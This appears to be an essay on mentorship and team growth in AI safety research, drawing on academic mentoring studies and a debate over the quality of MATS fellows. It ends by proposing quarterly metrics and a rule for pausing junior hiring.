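Kellogg Insight reports that students whose mentors later won prizes were almost six times as likely to become stars of their field. The researchers' own summary gives a two- to fourfold increase in the likelihood of winning prizes, entering the National Academy of Sciences or becoming a star. These students published less and had fewer citations than the comparison group for the first ten years and pulled ahead only in the second decade, so a manager who judged mentors by their juniors' early papers would have picked the wrong ones.

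### What selection leaves open

None of these studies assigned students to mentors at random. Ma and his colleagues came closest to correcting for this, but the most perceptive students may have recognised an exceptional mentor before any prize committee did. Prizewinners can also help former students in ways other than teaching, such as recommending them for jobs and awards.

The big-group result could partly reflect gaps in the records. Suppose a mentor trained six people and three became mentors, a survival rate of 50%. If two of the dropouts are missing from the database, the group appears to have four people and a survival rate of 75%. Missing dropouts would therefore make groups look both smaller and more successful. Xing and colleagues limited the study to the three best-recorded fields and controlled for how prominent the mentors were, which should reduce the problem but can't remove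 it.

*Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers* (Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues, 2018) used the same mentoring database but found a conflicting result. It examined 18,856 biomedical researchers who had trained under both a doctoral and a postdoctoral mentor. Sixty per cent never trained anyone themselves, but those whose mentors trained more people per decade were more likely to do so. The samples probably explain much of the conflict, because this one excluded anyone who left after a doctorate. Big groups may lose many people early but benefit those who stay.

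### How far the academic results carry over

Leaving academia is often a good decision. A student from a famous laboratory may have had better offers from industry, and universities have a limited number of permanent posts. Mathematics also differs from AI safety in that mathematicians don't usually put their names on their students' papers, as R&D World points out. AI safety mentors often do, which gives them a direct interest in keeping juniors on the mentors' own questions.

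If the physics figures carried over to the example team, doubling its juniors from two per mentor to four would reduce p, the share of each intake who become mentors, in the same proportion as from 61% to 33%. It would fall from 0.5 to 0.27, and growth under the simple formula would rise from 15% to only 17%, instead of the 40% it would reach if p stayed at 0.5. But the top and bottom quarters of academic groups may differ in size by much more than a factor of two. For example, a professor who trains 12 people at 33% produces four mentors, while one who trains three at 61% produces about two. Big groups can therefore be bad for the typical junior but good for the supply of mentors, and a manager has to decide how much each matters.

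An organisation's size may matter less than each mentor's load. NERDS, a Copenhagen research group that includes one of Xing's co-authors, describes itself as fairly big but with several mentors who aren't too busy. A team of 40 with 13 good mentors is more like NERDS than like one famous professor with 30 students.

### The dispute over MATS

AI safety has no studies of this kind, but Kidd and Habryka argued about the quality of MATS participants in November 2025, in the comments on *AI safety undervalues founders*. Kidd wrote that the bar had risen with every programme for four years. Habryka replied that it was very obvious to him that the quality of the median participant had fallen continuously over the last few cohorts. He said that half the participants couldn't really explain, by the end of the programme, why AI might threaten humanity's survival. He thought they might be better machine-learning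 researchers than the early fellows, but were worse contributors to the field.

Kidd pointed out that acceptance rates had fallen since summer 2022, from 33% to 4.3% for fellows (about 7% of those who completed every stage) and from 100% to 27% for mentors. He said that mentors' ratings of fellows, scores on a coding test and job placements had all consistently risen, though he had no charts ready. He thought Habryka's "half" was wrong. He agreed that fellows now probably spent far more time on experiments and less on reading about strategy than three years earlier, and he was glad of it.

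Habryka found the mentor ratings the most interesting of these and wanted to see them broken down by mentor. He suspected the average had risen because newer mentors mostly wanted machine-learning skill, which MATS had become good at finding. Kidd said this was "basically correct" and called it "a feature, not a bug". He saw a shift from theoretical to experimental research, and said the share of fellows inclined to create new research directions had probably fallen, though their number had generally grown.

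Kidd and Habryka agreed on much of what had happened. Kidd was measuring how well fellows do the research their mentors want, while Habryka was judging whether they understand the danger well enough to choose what research to do, so both could be right. Habryka accepted that people can often learn strategy and research taste on the job, but he was very pessimistic about recruiting people who don't already care deeply about the danger.

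Others in the discussion partly supported Habryka. Someone who had been in both the fourth and eighth cohorts guessed that quality had slipped slightly, because fewer people in the eighth had greatly impressed him. He also remembered more very incompetent people in the fourth. If he is right, ability varied less in the eighth cohort, and the average could have risen even though there were fewer outstanding researchers. He thought most fellows in the eighth cohort were very concerned about the danger from AI. A MATS mentor who attended the latest poster session thought a large majority of the projects looked shallow, though he acknowledged that deep work is hard to finish in three months.

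The evidence on both sides is thin. Habryka was generalising from conversations, and the fellows he meets may not be typical. Kidd runs the programme and was quoting unpublished trends. The coding scores are probably the weakest part of his case. In winter 2023–24 MATS could afford to test only a fifth to a third of each mentor's applicants, and planned to test more. Average scores among those admitted would rise as MATS tested more applicants, even if the fellows were no better at research.

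Ten-minute interviews with 40 randomly chosen fellows could have settled the factual part of the disagreement. Each fellow would have explained, without notes, why AI might be catastrophic, and two assessors, one trusted by each side, would have scored the answers. A sample of 40 would be accurate to within about 15 percentage points, which is enough to tell "half" from "hardly any".

### Why a falling acceptance rate settles little

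Habryka argued that the fall in the acceptance rate was what he would expect, because he thought more people were competing to get in and learning to look good on whatever MATS measured. This is a version of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops working well once people aim for it. Only a rising acceptance rate would have counted against his view. Kidd later said he hadn't meant the figure as evidence on its own.

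A hypothetical example shows how the acceptance rate can fall while both men are right. MATS took 31 fellows in 2022 at a rate of 33%, implying about 94 applicants, and 98 in 2025 at 4.3%, implying about 2,280. Suppose 40 of the 2022 applicants were excellent and MATS picked 24 of them, while 120 of the 2025 applicants were excellent and MATS picked 60. MATS would then have become nearly eight times as selective and found more than twice as many excellent people, but their share of the cohort would have fallen from 77% to 61%.

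This could happen because the people most committed to a small field tend to apply first. One commenter suggested that early cohorts were full of people who had followed AI safety for years, and that later cohorts couldn't be, because those people had already taken part.

Choosing only 27% of mentors raises quality by the selectors' standards. One critic complained that MATS had dropped nearly all the mentors working on what he considered the real problems. Kidd replied that the critic meant two people, and that MATS had relied on a committee of experts and on past fellows' feedback. A stricter committee with different tastes could also have chosen 27% of mentors and created a very different programme.

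### Whether fast growth dilutes a field

The argument over MATS is part of the older worry behind the 2022 memo against "mass movement building". *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns* responds to three versions of the complaint: that programmes train more people than there are jobs for, that they help companies make AI more capable, and that they fill the field with naive or overly deferential people.

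On jobs, MATS said that three former fellows had already started teams or organisations that employed others. On whether it was helping AI companies, it said that most fellows were already on course to work in AI, and that its demanding questions about safety and lower pay than an industry internship put off people who only wanted a career in AI. At the time, it recruited mainly by word of mouth and through AI safety networks, and required the background knowledge of an introductory course. Those filters would have favoured the kind of fellow Habryka missed in later cohorts. A programme that attracts thousands of applicants from outside those networks has to test for understanding deliberately if it wants the same kind of fellow.

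By 2025 Kidd said he didn't really understand the worry about dilution. He argued that if outreach brought in many weak people, funders and advanced programmes could keep their standards high, online forums could moderate more strictly, and as a last resort funders could slow the field's growth. He expected the larger field to achieve more in total even if the average researcher got worse.

Habryka thought this underestimated the people who are rejected. He argued that some will feel the field owes them a place, imitate whatever the selectors look for and press for lower standards, which makes every application less informative. Kidd hadn't felt much of that pressure at MATS but granted that it might come with time. Another commenter pointed out that investment banks and consulting firms face the same problem and seem to cope. But banks find out fairly soon whether a trader makes money, whereas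 a safety organisation may not learn for years whether a project was worthwhile.

One commenter compared the risk to "Eternal September", a name from 1993, when newcomers began joining the online discussion system Usenet all year round instead of mainly when students arrived each autumn. If newcomers arrive slowly enough, they can absorb a group's knowledge and habits and then pass them on. The commenter added that strict selection takes up experts' time and mistakenly rejects some good people, and that beginners need capable peers long before they reach a programme with high standards.

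A simple calculation suggests how slowly an organisation might need to grow. If 15% of staff leave each year and are replaced, an organisation growing by 25% a year will have 32% of its people in their first year. At 100% growth, about 57% will be in their first year, and newcomers become a majority at about 70% growth. Above that rate, a junior who asks a colleague how the team works will, more often than not, be asking another newcomer.

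In *Parallelizing AI alignment research* (2023), a memo for discussion, Kidd argued that individual organisations should stay small and focused, because one that outgrows its capacity to manage research dilutes its vision. He thought Redwood Research had shrunk partly because it couldn't train or hire more research managers. This is compatible with the 2025 reassurance, since a field can grow by adding small organisations, but the 2023 warning matters more for someone setting the growth rate of a single team.

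### Juniors who only defer

Good supervision can also lead juniors to adopt their mentor's opinions without examining them. *Exaptation* (2024), a study of academic careers, describes close collaboration with a mentor as a source of support that can turn into dependence. Ma and his colleagues found that the most successful students of future prizewinners went on to work on different topics from their mentors.

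MATS tells its fellows to "download but don't defer", meaning they should learn how their mentor thinks and then decide for themselves. At the time of its reply to critics, it required each fellow to submit a research plan a month into the main phase, explaining what danger the project addresses and how the work would help. It also housed fellows with people from other mentors' groups, and several had changed mentors when their interests diverged. As evidence that fellows were thinking independently, Kidd noted that some had published useful criticisms of their mentors' research agendas. This shows the approach can work, but it wouldn't reveal fellows who quietly agreed with everything.

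A second mentor may help. Liénard and colleagues found that researchers were more likely to become mentors if their two mentors had different expertise and their own work drew on both. The most capable people may be the ones who manage to combine the two, so the second mentor may not be the cause. Still, meeting for an hour a month with somebody who disagrees with the main mentor takes little time and gives the team another view of the junior's progress.

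### What to record each quarter

A growing team needs measures that can change within months, and career outcomes and most publications take longer than that. Suppose a team of 20 has six mentors, 12 juniors, a research manager and an engineer, and aims to give each junior three hours of mentoring a week. The research manager could collect the four figures in the table in about a day each quarter. The warning levels are untested suggestions.

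| What to record | Where to find it | Suggested warning level |
|---|---|---|
| Mentoring hours per junior per week | Mentors' calendars | Average below 2.5 |
| Mentor meetings cancelled and not held within a week | Research manager's log | More than 20% |
| Projects stopped or substantially changed because of what the team learned | List of current projects | None all quarter |
| Mentors who spend less than a day a week on their own research | Mentors' calendars | Two or more of the six |

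Cancelled meetings are probably the earliest sign that mentorship is getting worse, because an overloaded mentor will skip meetings long before admitting to having too many juniors. If 20% of meetings are cancelled, a junior who should have 13 weekly meetings in a quarter misses two or three.

If no project is stopped or redirected for several months, that is a sign that mentors aren't looking closely. If each of the 12 juniors' projects has a 15% chance of needing to end or change course in a given quarter, there is about a 14% chance that none will in one quarter, and only a 2% chance that none will in two consecutive quarters. After two quarters without any changes, the more likely explanation is that juniors are continuing with work an attentive mentor would have questioned.

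The record of mentors' own research can reveal a problem that the first row misses. Conscientious mentors may keep up three hours per junior by giving up their own projects. The juniors' hours then look fine, but the mentors will gradually lose touch with which methods work, and some will leave for jobs where they can do research again.

The same file should also include some information that accumulates more slowly, without a warning level. The team should note why each person left and what share of each year's intake can work independently. It can also ask every junior each quarter whether their mentor found a serious problem that the junior had missed. This is more informative than a satisfaction score, although juniors should answer "yes" less often as they approach independence.

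Twice a year, someone other than the mentor could spend ten minutes with each junior. The junior would explain, without notes or AI, why the project matters, what result would end it, and where the mentor might be wrong. A junior who can't say where the mentor might be wrong may be deferring too much. If half the juniors struggle to explain why their projects matter, the team has the problem that Habryka thought he saw at MATS.

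These figures will stop being useful if managers reward people for them. For example, a mentor whose bonus depends on stopping projects will have a reason to stop some that should continue.

### When to pause hiring

A team could agree to stop making offers to juniors if two of the four figures reach their warning level in the same quarter, or if one does for two quarters running. It would resume offers after a full quarter with no warnings, if it also had fewer than two juniors per mentor. This rule is a suggestion too.

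Requiring two warnings avoids most false alarms. If each figure reached its warning level by chance in one quarter in ten, independently of the others, at least one would do so in 34% of quarters and two or more in about 5%. With the rule about consecutive quarters included, the team would pause unnecessarily about once every three years.

Suppose the team of 20 hires three juniors in April, because the director expects one of the existing juniors to start mentoring soon.

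| | January–March | April–June | July–September | October–December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentors | 6 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Juniors | 12 | 15 | 15 | 14 |
| Mentoring hours per junior | 3.0 | 2.4 (warning) | 2.0 (warning) | 2.6 |
| Meetings cancelled | 8% | 15% | 24% (warning) | 12% |
| Projects stopped or changed | 2 | 1 | 0 (warning) | 2 |
| Mentors with little time for research | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Decision | Hire | Investigate | Pause | Stay paused |

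One warning in the spring doesn't stop hiring, but the director should then ask what will happen if a mentor leaves. In July a mentor leaves, three figures reach their warning levels, and the team pauses hiring. The figures recover in October, when the junior finally becomes a mentor, but the team still has 14 juniors for six mentors, so it waits to hire. At the usual pace, two more juniors will finish in about seven months. If one of them stays as a mentor, the team will have seven mentors and 12 juniors, with room for two more juniors.

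If the director had hired nobody in April, the departure in July would have left five mentors with 12 juniors, or exactly two and a half hours per junior, which would not have triggered a warning. The director's mistake was to count a mentor the team didn't have yet. A team that grows much faster, such as one that doubles in a year and ends up with about four juniors per mentor, would get the same warnings too late to avoid years of overload.

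The hiring pause should apply only to juniors, because hiring an experienced mentor relieves the problem. The team should still honour offers that candidates have already accepted. It helps to tell funders about the rule before taking their money, because a director who has promised them rapid growth may look for reasons to ignore the warnings.
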